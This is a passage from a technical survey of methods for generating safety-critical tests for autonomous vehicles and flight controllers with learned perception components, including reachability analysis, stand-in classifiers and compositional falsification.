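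Goyal and colleagues trace the departures from the plan to two mismatches. Interfuser's speed varied by about 1 metre per second either way, while the model's ego car drove at a constant speed. The scripts set how far the other cars drove along the road, not where they were relative to the ego car, so those cars sometimes missed their cells when the ego car was faster or slower than expected. The simulator's cars also accelerated at up to 12 metres per second squared and braked at more than 15, while the model's limits were 5.6 and 4.6. Some of the other cars crashed into each other while changing lanes.

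These mismatches limit which systems the method can test. Goyal and colleagues also tried two other highly ranked agents, but one stopped whenever a car drew level in the next lane, and the other changed lanes unpredictably at the start of a run. They chose Interfuser partly because its behaviour was closer to the model's.

In one planned collision, both cars overtook Interfuser and moved in front of it, then slowly changed lanes to the left. Interfuser hit one of them before that car had left the lane. The record shows that Interfuser kept the throttle open and did not brake for more than two seconds before the impact. The perception output appeared to put the other car in the wrong place, so Goyal and colleagues consider the learned component the probable cause.

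The study had no random-sampling baseline, so it doesn't show that sampling would have missed these failures. About one run in six ended in a collision, and having two cars cut in at random around a slow car might have produced many of the same crashes.

Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable, because the published script switches off collision avoidance in the other cars. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate crash scenarios, counts a crash as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the two seconds before it, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. The stopping distance in metres is v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5, where v is the speed in metres per second. At Interfuser's 5 metres per second, that is about 3.4 metres. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) also separates avoidable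 from unavoidable collisions. It generates every combination of manoeuvres at a junction that could lead to a collision, then refines them into simulations.

### Shrinking the space in which a car can escape

A tester can build the scenario so that the car still has an escape route, instead of checking afterwards whether a crash was avoidable. This requires a model of how the car can move, but not of the software that drives it.

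Suppose a car is 50 metres from an obstacle that blocks the road, and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. Its shortest stopping distance from speed v is v²/16. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres, so it can brake gently or late and still stop before the obstacle. At 28 metres per second it needs 49 metres and has to brake hard almost at once. At 29 metres per second it needs more than 52 metres, and no driver could prevent the crash. The hardest test that the car can still pass is just below the speed at which a crash becomes unavoidable.

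Althoff and Lutz (2018), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles*, extended this idea to steering and moving traffic. They compute every state that the car could be in at time t if it had avoided all collisions so far and could go on avoiding them until the end of the test. The road surface that the car could occupy in those states is its *drivable area*. If A(S, t) is the size of that area in scenario S, their program looks for the scenario that minimises

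∫ w(t) (A(S, t) − A_ref(t))² dt

where A_ref(t) is the size the tester wants and w(t) determines how much each moment counts. Choosing a small positive A_ref gives a scenario that is hard but still has a solution.

The program changes only the starting positions and speeds of the vehicles. It shifts each value slightly, recomputes the drivable area, and estimates how strongly that value affects it. From these estimates it calculates a combined change. The estimates assume that effects are proportional and add up, so the combined change may be too large and leave no drivable area. In that case the program repeatedly halves the change to the most influential value until some drivable area returns.

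The tester also decides how to treat the other traffic. If the tester assumes that each vehicle follows one known path, the car under test only has to avoid those paths. If the tester allows for every movement the other vehicles could make, all the space they might occupy counts as blocked, which leaves a much smaller drivable area.

Althoff and Lutz give three examples, which took between 0.4 and 35 seconds to compute. In the simplest, a car approaches a stationary obstacle, and the program raises the car's speed from 20 to 44.8 metres per second, about 160 kilometres an hour. In the most complex, a construction site blocks the car's lane on a rural road. The program raises the car's speed and moves an oncoming truck into the narrow section. The car has to brake hard for the truck, then get through the gap before a second oncoming vehicle arrives.

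No driving system was run on any of these scenarios, so the examples show that the program can make traffic tighter, but not that the resulting scenarios expose failures. The program also isn't guaranteed to find the most critical scenario.

The method's main advantage is that its scenarios do not depend on a particular driving system. *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles* (Klischat, 2023) uses the reachable set as a stand-in for any motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path. A developer can therefore reuse the scenarios after changing the software. But the method does not account for the weaknesses of the actual system. If a classifier fails to recognise a parked trailer on an empty road, a search for small drivable areas would not target that scene.

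*Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Klischat and Althoff, 2019) later replaced the proportional estimates with an evolutionary search, which varies and recombines the more promising scenarios. *Scenario Factory* (Klischat, Irani Liu and colleagues) took road layouts from OpenStreetMap and filled them with simulated traffic, which removed the need for recorded drives. Its open-source successor, *Scenario Factory 2.0* (Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues, 2025), adds new ways of simulating the traffic.

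The size of the drivable area is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A car surrounded by traffic moving at a steady speed has a very small drivable area, but only has to keep its lane and speed. *Determining the Tactical Challenge of Scenarios to Efficiently Test Automated Driving Systems* (2024) therefore uses the drivable area to find the easiest manoeuvre that gets the car through the scenario. It then rates the scenario by the number and difficulty of the lane changes in that manoeuvre.

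*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for crashes that a better driver could have avoided, but uses a formula instead of a reachable set. At each moment, the formula produces a score by comparing the gap between the ego car and an attacking car with the distance needed under the hardest possible braking, and it allows for swerving. A negative score means that neither braking nor steering could prevent the collision. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) then teaches the attacking car to endanger the ego car while keeping the score above a threshold. The score covers only these two cars, so unlike a drivable area, it does not show that a free path exists through the rest of the traffic.

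In eight kinds of traffic situation in CARLA, 89.3% of ScenePilot's runs ended in a collision, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier generator. These are averages over three simple controllers whose only inputs are four numbers, including one that indicates whether a vehicle is ahead. More capable systems crashed less often. In left turns across oncoming traffic, TransFuser, an agent that drives from raw sensor data, crashed in 16% of ScenePilot's runs and 4% of another generator's. After Ruan and colleagues trained one of the simple controllers further on ScenePilot's scenarios, its collision rate on routes held back for testing fell from 85% to 7%, so most of those collisions were avoidable.

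### Tests that react to the system

The other cars in the VIVAS study followed fixed scripts, which failed when Interfuser did something unexpected. In *Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems*, Graebener, Badithela and colleagues (2024) describe this as a general weakness of tests made from model-checker counterexamples. If the system deviates from the expected run, the test is inconclusive. They instead compute a strategy that specifies what the test environment does in each situation the system may create.

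The tester supplies a model of the system's possible actions, the system's own objective, and a test objective that the system does not know. For example, a robot has to reach a room at the far end of a building, and the tester wants it to cross a ramp and a stretch of rough floor on the way, in either order. A door that stays locked until the robot has crossed both surfaces forces it to complete the test but lets it choose the order. If the door never opened, the robot could not reach the room.

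Graebener and colleagues find such restrictions automatically by treating the possible runs as a flow through a network from the start to the goal. Each point in the network records the system's state and how much of the test objective it has completed. Blocking an action cuts one connection. An optimiser looks for the fewest cuts that block every route that skips the test objective but leave open a route that completes it. A cut can become a permanent obstacle, a temporary one, or a position that a moving test agent occupies at the right time. If the agent cannot move in the required way, the program rules out that solution and looks for another.

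The method needs no model of the software that chooses among the actions. It guarantees that every run in which the system reaches its goal also completes the test objective, but a system that stops halfway may never reach the difficult part of the test. The optimisation problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, though the program handles problems with thousands of yes-or-no variables. In experiments on simulated grids and with a pair of four-legged robots, the system took different routes depending on its decisions, but always went through the test objective.

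These strategies cover discrete choices such as which corridor to take. Graebener and colleagues leave exact timing, friction and similar quantities to falsification tools, which can adjust them once the strategy is fixed.

### Generating tests from driving rules

STADA (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing driving agents, uses a simpler kind of reaction. It starts from traffic laws written in temporal logic. Each law has a precondition, such as "the car is behind a bicycle and later in front of it", and a requirement, such as keeping a safe distance throughout. A drive in which the car never passes the bicycle cannot test that law.

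STADA finds the different ways to satisfy a precondition. For example, it splits "A or B" into A alone, B alone, and both together. For each case, it places the vehicles, computes their paths, and runs the simulation in CARLA. During the run, it slows other vehicles down when they are ahead of the car under test and speeds them up when they are behind, so they stay close enough to interact.

Saha and colleagues tested Interfuser and a version of TransFuser on preconditions drawn from Virginia's driving laws. The preconditions could be satisfied in 15 physically possible ways. STADA covered 12 of them with each agent in about 80 simulations. Placing the same number of vehicles at random covered two or three, and placing ten times as many covered five. STADA's coverage passed that of the denser random traffic after about a dozen simulations.

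Unlike the VIVAS study, this one includes a comparison with random sampling, but the comparison measures which situations occurred, not how often the agents broke a law. The random baseline was also fairly weak. It placed vehicles anywhere on a town map, although some of the laws apply only at junctions with stop signs, and most junctions in CARLA have traffic lights. Random placement near stop signs would probably have done better.

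Two of the three cases that STADA missed depended on things a generator cannot control. One required two vehicles to arrive at a junction in exactly the same frame, at 20 frames per second, though STADA did cover a version with a looser time limit. The other required the car under test to overtake in the oncoming lane. STADA planned such routes, but neither agent followed them.

RoadLogic, another tool from 2026, concentrates on concretisation (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026, *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*). It starts from scenarios in OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry language in which an engineer describes what should happen in the traffic but not how. A logic solver finds a rough plan on a grid with one-second steps. A motion planner turns the plan into smooth, physically possible driving, and a monitor rejects any run that doesn't match the description.

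All 70 RoadLogic runs, ten for each of seven descriptions, matched their descriptions. In the VIVAS study, only 186 of 432 runs followed the plan. RoadLogic wouldn't necessarily do better with Interfuser, though. In its experiments, the planner drove every vehicle towards its assigned waypoints, so no independent driver could disrupt the plan. The 70 runs also varied little, because the solver tended to change only the last step of its previous plan. When Bartocci and colleagues varied the starting distances and other settings, the runs became more diverse, but some no longer matched and others timed out.

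A run can meet every condition in the description without showing the intended manoeuvre. In one "overtake", the front car moved into the left lane during the manoeuvre, and the rear car ended up ahead of it in that lane without having driven around it in the usual sense. The engineers had to add a condition that the front car keep its lane. Bartocci and colleagues measured how well runs matched their descriptions and how much the runs varied, but did not look for failures in a driving system.

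### A flight controller with faulty sensors

Researchers have since applied the VIVAS method to aerospace again. In *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) used COMPASTA, a design tool that includes the VIVAS stages and builds on the European Space Agency's software for embedded systems. ROSACE is a public benchmark controller that holds an airliner's altitude, vertical speed and airspeed. The researchers added sensor faults to see which requirements the controller would then violate.

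The abstract model has to simplify the flight equations because nuXmv cannot handle their non-linear form. The simulation uses the original equations, so an error in the simplification can change which tests the tool generates but not whether a given test passes.

In the experiments, the aircraft has 10 seconds to come within 5% of a commanded vertical speed of 2.5 metres per second, and must then stay in that range. Other requirements limit overshoot, response time, and the remaining error. The faults are random noise at several levels and a gradual loss of signal at two rates, in the vertical-speed sensor, the airspeed sensor, or both. COMPASTA's model checker generates a scenario for each combination the engineer asks it to cover.

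At the normal noise level, the controller met all the requirements. At the next level it no longer settled in time, and with still more noise it also overshot. Gradual signal loss always prevented it from settling. With three copies of each sensor and a voting rule that ignores a single outlier, the controller met every requirement even when one copy of each sensor was faulty.

Bozzano and colleagues also ran the faults in ordinary simulation, without the formal model. The two methods gave the same result for all 56 combinations of 14 fault settings and four requirements. The researchers present this as confirmation that the methods are consistent, but it also means that the model checker found no failure that plain simulation missed. Both methods covered the same short list of faults, which an engineer could also have generated with a simple loop.

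The reported benefits are less manual work and a formal check that the tests cover the chosen combinations. COMPASTA builds the monitors from the written requirements, whereas in ordinary simulation an engineer has to build them by hand. COMPASTA can also model learned components, but the ROSACE controller has none, so this study did not test how well the method handles them.

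## Replacing the learned component with a perfect, always-wrong or arbitrary one

The VIVAS highway model gave its ego car the exact positions of the other cars, which in effect replaced the learned component with a perfect one. A tester can also replace it with one that is always wrong, or with an arbitrary one, which may give any output at any step. None of these replacements requires a formal description of the network, but they support different conclusions.

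### What each stand-in shows

If the system fails even with a perfect component, the cause lies in the controller, the vehicle or the scenario. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) therefore begin with this check in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, which analyses an aircraft that taxis by camera. The check lets them find and fix errors in the controller and the aircraft's dynamics before they consider the network.

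Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, found a failure in Apollo, an open-source driving system, that better perception would not have prevented. They bypassed Apollo's perception software and gave its planner a list of nearby objects directly from the simulator, with adjustable errors. When a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, Apollo failed whether the listed positions were wrong or exact, because the planner could not handle the situation.

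If the system passes with a perfect component, that is no evidence about the real system, whose component makes errors. In the seven-state braking model, for example, an analysis that assumed a perfect classifier would miss the collision.

An always-wrong classifier with two outputs, such as "obstacle" and "no obstacle", reverses every correct answer. With three labels, there are two ways to misread each image, and a distance estimate can be wrong by any amount, so "always wrong" no longer describes a single component. If the analysis finds a collision when the classifier is always wrong, then errors can cause one, but the real classifier may never be wrong for long enough.

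An arbitrary component, like the classifier in the seven-state model, can give any output, right or wrong, including every output the real network gives. If the rest of the model also over-approximates the real system, a failure unreachable in the model is unreachable in the real system. A witness trace may still be spurious, because it may need outputs that the real component never gives, as with the black-box multiplier in chip verification.

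| Stand-in | If the model reaches a failure | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | The component's errors are not to blame | No conclusion about the real system |
| Always wrong | A lasting error can cause a failure | A lasting error is harmless, but a passing one may not be |
| Arbitrary | Some sequence of outputs causes a failure, but the real component may never produce it | No component can cause a failure, if the rest of the model is an over-approximation |

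### Compositional falsification line by line

Dreossi and colleagues use the perfect and always-wrong stand-ins to decide where to look for harmful misclassifications. They call the method compositional falsification, because it analyses the classifier and the rest of the system separately and then combines the results. Their algorithm takes a simulator of the full system and a requirement in temporal logic, and goes through these steps:

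1. Separate the system into its actual classifier and a copy of the system in which a perfect classifier takes its place.
2. Find the set S⁺ of inputs for which this copy satisfies the requirement. The remaining inputs fail even with perfect classification.
3. Make another copy of the system, with a classifier that is always wrong.
4. Find the set S⁻ of inputs for which that copy satisfies the requirement.
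5. Subtract S⁻ from S⁺. What is left is the *region of uncertainty*, the inputs that are safe if the classifier is always right and unsafe if it is always wrong.
6. Search the region for inputs whose pictures the actual classifier misreads.
7. Run the full system, with its actual classifier, on those inputs and keep the ones that violate the requirement.
8. Return these failures together with the inputs from step 2 that fail even with perfect classification.

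This method takes less computation because most of the work doesn't involve images. Steps 2 and 4 need only quantities such as starting speed and distance, because both stand-ins work without an image. Step 6 needs images but runs only the classifier, without simulating a drive. The full system runs only in step 7, on a short list of inputs. If none of them makes the system fail, the tester updates the region and searches again until they find a failure or run out of time.

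Dreossi and colleagues find S⁺ and S⁻ by simulating a sample of inputs and recording which ones satisfy the requirement. The borders of the region are therefore approximate, and the sampling can miss a narrow strip of unsafe inputs between two samples. A formal tool could compute both sets exactly on a model small enough for exhaustive reachability analysis.

### The emergency-braking experiment

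Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary vehicle. The car starts at a speed of 0 to 40 mph and a distance of 0 to 60 metres, and the distance must always stay above zero. A radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier to detect the vehicle, so only starts beyond 30 metres can belong to the region of uncertainty.

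A generator produced the pictures by placing a car on a desert road, using three settings between 0 and 1 for the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. In the published examples, 40 metres corresponds to a distance setting of 0.2 and 56 metres to 0.28, so one unit is 200 metres. Distances of 30 to 60 metres therefore correspond to settings from 0.15 to 0.3, and the analysis can ignore the other 85% of the possible pictures.

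To find misread pictures, Dreossi and colleagues spread 1,000 test points evenly over the three settings and ran AlexNet, a widely used image classifier, on the resulting pictures. They interpolated between the results to map where AlexNet fails. On 300 further random pictures, the map's predictions of AlexNet's results were wrong 8.7% of the time. The map was accurate enough to show that AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss cars in the middle of the road.

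They then ran the full system on starts from the region, with pictures at a brightness of 0.2:

| Starting speed and distance | Position of the car in the picture | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | middle of the road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | right lane | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | middle of the road | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | left lane | 12.41 |

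A robustness value of −24.60 means the simulated car ended up 24.6 metres past the point of collision, so it doesn't measure how severe the crash was.

The most convincing evidence comes from the two pairs with the same speed and distance, where only the other car's position in the picture changes. AlexNet recognises the car in one case but not in the other, and the collision occurs only when it fails to recognise the car.

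The misclassification may not be the only fault. A car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) can stop within 30 metres by braking gently, at about 2.1 metres per second squared, so the radar alone should have given enough warning to avoid the first collision in the table. The controller probably contributed by braking too late or too lightly once the radar detected the obstacle.

Three other candidates did not lead to a collision. One of them, at 28 mph and 50 metres, gave a robustness value of +9.93. Dreossi and colleagues mark these as benign misclassifications. The lack of collisions is surprising, because an always-wrong classifier should cause one from every start in the region. Either the error did not last until the radar took over, or these starts lie just outside the true region, since its borders are only known approximately.

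Inception-v3, another image classifier, recognised more of the pictures than AlexNet but missed one car despite recognising many similar ones. That car was 4.88 metres away, where the system uses the radar and ignores the classifier, so the error could not change which speeds led to a collision from that distance.

In a further experiment, the car had to brake for cows in a driving simulator. Its classifier labeled 95% of the validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues searched the classifier's images directly for errors, without using the perfect and always-wrong copies. They then ran simulations with some of the misclassified images, and most of these simulations ended in a collision. Braking depended on the classifier alone, with no radar to make some of its errors harmless.

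Neither experiment compared the method with random testing. AlexNet missed cars over a large part of the middle of the road, so random pictures of distant cars would probably have exposed the same weakness. The experiments show that the method can separate harmful errors from harmless ones, but not that random testing would have missed the harmful ones.

### Searching whole drives instead of pictures

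Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, object to starting from still pictures. They instead search simulations of the whole system, guided by the robustness value. In one test, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. When they kept the colours and vehicle models the same but varied the starting positions and a pedestrian's walking speed, the search found a run in which the car failed to detect the white vehicle and drove into the back of it. A tester who dismisses a misread picture after one harmless run may therefore miss a failure.

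Searching whole drives makes it harder to identify the cause of a collision. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, address this by including the cause in the requirement, which states that no system failure may occur shortly after a sensor fault. In a scenario with a jaywalking pedestrian, 67 of the first 195 tests violated it. The requirement links the fault and the failure only by their timing, so the fault may not have caused the collision. Repeating the run with a perfect component would show whether it did.

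The 2019 study also warns that leaving out or simplifying the sensors may be dangerous, because they interact with the vehicle's movement. A hard turn, for example, tilts a roof-mounted sensor and changes its effective range. A perfect or always-wrong stand-in leaves out such effects, but an arbitrary one covers them because it allows every output that a tilted sensor could lead to.

### When one error is worse than two

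The region of uncertainty excludes an input as harmless if the system is safe both when the classifier is always right and when it is always wrong. This assumes that the system is also safe when the classifier is right in one frame and wrong in the next, as a real classifier can be.

Suppose a car reaches an obstacle in the centre of a wide road after two steps. At each step, the car moves 1 metre left if the classifier detects the obstacle and 1 metre right if it does not. The car crashes if it is within 1 metre of the centre when it reaches the obstacle. It can start anywhere from −4 to 4 metres, with negative positions to the left of the centre.

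| Classifier outputs | Total sideways movement | Arrival from a start at 0 | Starts that lead to a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| detect, detect | 2 m left | −2 | 1 to 3 |
| detect, miss | none | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| miss, detect | none | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| miss, miss | 2 m right | 2 | −3 to −1 |

A car that starts at 0 safely passes the obstacle on the left if the classifier is always correct, and on the right if it is always wrong. If the classifier makes one error, in either step, the car hits the obstacle.

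The region of uncertainty contains the starts that are safe in the first row and unsafe in the last, namely those from −3 to −1. The start at 0 is outside this region, so the algorithm never checks whether the classifier misreads a picture there and never runs the full system from it.

An arbitrary component allows all four rows, so a start is unsafe if any row leads to a crash. Starts from −3 to 3 are therefore unsafe. Removing those that crash even with perfect classification leaves the range from −3 to 1. This range includes 0, but it is 4 metres wide, so the tester has twice as much road to search for misread pictures as in the 2-metre region of uncertainty.

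Dreossi and colleagues also describe a shorter version of their algorithm that skips the always-wrong copy and searches every input that is safe with a perfect classifier. In this example it would search 6 of the 8 metres, including the start at 0, so it would not miss the failure at this stage. However, it would also search starts from which no sequence of outputs leads to a crash.

The same example shows a problem with the last step of the algorithm. From a start at 2 metres, the car crashes if the classifier is always right, but a single error keeps it at 2 metres and prevents the crash. The algorithm reports this start as a failure without running the full system on it. If the actual classifier makes that error, the report is a false alarm. Running the full system on these inputs too would eliminate such false alarms.

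The gap matters more for proofs than for finding failures. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the method could also prove a system safe if a tool verified both copies and then covered the whole region of uncertainty. The two-step car, starting at 0, would pass this check but could still crash. A valid proof must either use an arbitrary component or also show that a lasting error is the worst one.

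### Intermittent errors in driving systems

Errors that change over time also occur in practice. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but then repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it treated the pedestrian as stationary or as moving along the neighbouring lane. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

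In the accident, the system predicted the wrong path even while the label stayed at "vehicle", so a constant wrong label might not have been safe either. The label changes did separate harm by erasing the object's earlier positions, which the system needed for a better prediction. Uber later altered the software to keep those positions when the label changes.

Piazzoni and colleagues recreated part of this failure in Apollo. Their simulated perception detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated the person as a new object. When this happened in about half of the frames, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Because every detection was correct, a stand-in that only switches between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" could not represent the error. An arbitrary component covers only the outputs the engineer models, and here the model would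 also need to include whether the system recognises the pedestrian as the same object from one frame to the next.

In another test, Apollo followed a car that disappeared from the object list at random intervals. Its success rate rose with the share of frames in which it detected the car, but only up to about 75%. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports a similar result for simulated highway driving. When the car ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new car when it reappeared and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision.

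A driving system that never detected the car ahead would presumably hit it too, so the region of uncertainty would include these situations. But to reproduce the collision, the tester needs a stretch of road on which the classifier fails to detect the car for long enough to cause a crash, since a single misread image is not enough.

### When a lasting error is the worst case

For some systems, the always-wrong classifier is the worst possible one. This is true if the tester can rank states by safety so that three conditions hold. First, a wrong output always leads to a state no safer than the one a right output leads to. Second, if one state is no safer than another and both receive the same kind of output, right or wrong, their successors keep that order. Third, every state ranked below a failure is also a failure. By induction, the always-wrong run is then always in a state no safer than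 that of any other run from the same start. So if the always-wrong run avoids failure, every other run does too, and the region of uncertainty includes every start from which the classifier's outputs determine whether the system fails.

The seven-state braking model meets these conditions because each miss brings the car 10 metres closer and nothing later makes up for it. The model in which the car swerves left or right does not, because whether a move to the right is good or bad depends on where the car is and what the classifier outputs next.

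*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) studies a closely related assumption and uses it to simplify calculations of failure probabilities. One example is a water tank that must neither run dry nor overflow. Reading "full" is the dangerous error when the tank is nearly empty, and reading "empty" is the dangerous error when it is nearly full, so neither output is always the worse one.

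The assumption can fail even for emergency braking. Cleaveland and colleagues describe a car that starts 20 metres from an obstacle, which its classifier detects half of the time. The car brakes at 10 metres per second squared within 11 metres of the obstacle, but at only 3 farther away. A car travelling at 9 metres per second is safer here than one travelling at 8. After one second without braking, the faster car is 11 metres away and will brake hard at the next detection, while the slower car is 12 metres away and will brake only lightly.

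Cleaveland and colleagues found that their assumptions held in most states and that, despite the exceptions, their estimates did not overstate safety in practice. That may be good enough for estimating an overall probability, but it is less reassuring for finding rare failures, which may lie among the exceptions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a similar ranking to correct perception errors while a system is running. It requires that any control action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe.

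### The cost of allowing any output

With an arbitrary component, the number of flagged inputs grows with the length of the run. If the swerving car takes ten steps instead of two and can start anywhere on a wider road, the flagged range is 20 metres wide, while the region of uncertainty is still 2 metres wide. In much of the flagged range, the car crashes only if the classifier behaves in a very particular way. A car that starts at 0, for example, crashes only if the classifier is wrong in exactly five of the ten steps.

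The arbitrary stand-in also requires more computation. Two possible outputs at each of ten steps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, so simulating them one by one would take 1,024 runs for each start. Reachability analysis avoids most of this work by merging sequences that lead to the same state. After ten steps the car can be in only 11 positions, because its position depends on the number of errors and not their order. With 100 steps there are 101 positions but more than 10³⁰ sequences. The always-wrong stand-in needs just one additional run per start, which makes it attractive when the only model available is a simulator.

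The witness traces also make the search for pictures more demanding. For the two-step car at 0, a trace might be "detect, miss". The tester needs a scene in which the classifier recognises the obstacle from the first position but misses it from the second, for example because the sun starts to reflect off the obstacle. A search for single misread pictures would cover only the second position.

A tester can reduce false alarms by limiting the errors that the arbitrary component may make. If the ten-step car's classifier can be wrong at most twice, the flagged range shrinks from 20 metres to 4. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, describes errors over whole drives in a form that could serve as such a limit. One example is the set of drives in which the system misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the states. Other methods replace the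 component with measured error rates. With any such limit, a finding of "unreachable" applies to the real system only if the real component stays within the limit.

For components that output a number, the limit can be a bound on the size of the error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) models the estimated state as the true state plus an error, which may take the worst value within its bounds at every moment. It then computes the starting states from which some sequence of errors leads to failure. Because the error can change at any time, the analysis includes intermittent errors like the one that defeats the region of uncertainty.

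If the controller is simple enough for an exact calculation, the method also returns the worst sequence of errors, which a tester can use as a target. For a neural-network controller, Lin and colleagues instead calculate a range that contains all its possible outputs, which may add behaviour the controller never shows. They note that the error bounds can always be made wide enough to contain every error that occurs in use, but wider bounds make the analysis more conservative. If the bounds are too narrow, an error outside them can cause a failure that the analysis ruled out.

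## Putting the learned component back into the reachability analysis

A tester who has the trained network can use its actual outputs in the reachability analysis instead of a stand-in or an assumed limit on its errors. One way is to run the network at many states and give the recorded outputs to the analysis. This works for a network of any size but leaves gaps between the sampled states. The other way is to write the network's weights into the analysis as arithmetic, which covers every state in a region but so far works only for fairly small networks.

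### Computing the distance to failure backwards

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, took the sampling route. They use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, to compute the *backward reachable set*, which contains the starting states from which the system ends up in a given set of unsafe states. The method starts from a function l(x) that gives the distance from state x to the unsafe set. It is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. The *value function* V is the smallest distance that occurs during a run:

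V(x, t) = min l(x(τ)), taken over all times τ from t to T

Here x(τ) is the state at time τ of a run that starts from x at time t, and T is the end of the period under study. If V(x, t) is zero or negative, the run enters the unsafe set, so x belongs to the backward reachable set. V is the robustness value of the requirement "always stay outside the unsafe set", computed for every starting point at once.

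The calculation begins at time T, when nothing is left of the run and V equals l. For a moment Δt earlier,

V(x, t) = min( l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) )

where x′ is the state to which the controller takes the system from x. The program repeats this step until it arrives back at the start of the period. As Δt shrinks to zero, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, which existing software solves on a grid of states.

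For example, a neural network steers an aircraft along a runway whose right edge is 10 metres from the centreline. At each step, the network steers the aircraft 2 metres towards the centreline, except when the aircraft is 6 or 8 metres to the right of it. There, the network mistakes a painted side stripe for the centreline and steers 2 metres outwards.

| Position | Next position | V at the end | V one step earlier | V two steps earlier |
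|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 m | 0 m | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 m | 2 m | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 m | 8 m | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 m | 10 m | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two time steps left, the aircraft leaves the runway if it starts at 6 or 8 metres, although a perfect network would bring it back from either position. The program needed only one network output for each position, which it reused at every time step.

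### The TaxiNet aircraft

Chakraborty and Bansal applied the method to TaxiNet, a benchmark system in which a neural network steers a small aircraft along a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up. A Cessna 208B with a camera on its right wing taxis at 5 metres per second. The network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A formula then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. An aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and parallel to it therefore steers back at 3.7 degrees. A state is unsafe if the aircraft is 10 metres or more from the centreline, because it has then left the runway.

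The backward calculation needs the steering angle at every state. That angle depends on the camera picture, and no formula gives the picture for a state. But software that works on a grid needs the angle only at the grid points. Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid with 101 values each for sideways position, distance along the runway and heading. For each of the 1,030,301 states, a flight simulator rendered one picture, the network made its estimates from the picture, and the formula turned them into a steering command.

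Concretisation is easy here because every grid state is already an exact simulator setting. The method also catches the intermittent errors that the region of uncertainty misses. If the network is right at one state and wrong at the next, the calculation uses both outputs in that order.

Chakraborty and Bansal then repeated the calculation with the perfect stand-in, a network that always estimates the position and heading correctly. Its unsafe set was a strict subset of the real network's, so the real network's errors cause the failures from the extra starting states. They had expected a subset, but not every system produces one. In the earlier example of the swerving car, a single error prevented a crash that perfect classification would have caused.

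Most of the extra starts were near the runway's edges. When an aircraft there points away from the centreline, little of the runway is in view, and the network misestimates the aircraft's position. The unsafe set was also larger on the right, because the camera on the right wing captures less of the runway from there.

About 110 metres along the runway, the unsafe set was unusually large for aircraft starting on the right. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of these starts and looked at the pictures. The network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it until the aircraft left the runway. To test this explanation, they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, and the aircraft then taxied correctly from the same start.

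It also taxied correctly from there at night, when the marking was too dark for the network to pick out. But from some starts near the left edge, about 190 metres along, the network could not make out the centreline in the dark and steered the aircraft off the runway.

### What the 6.5 hours bought

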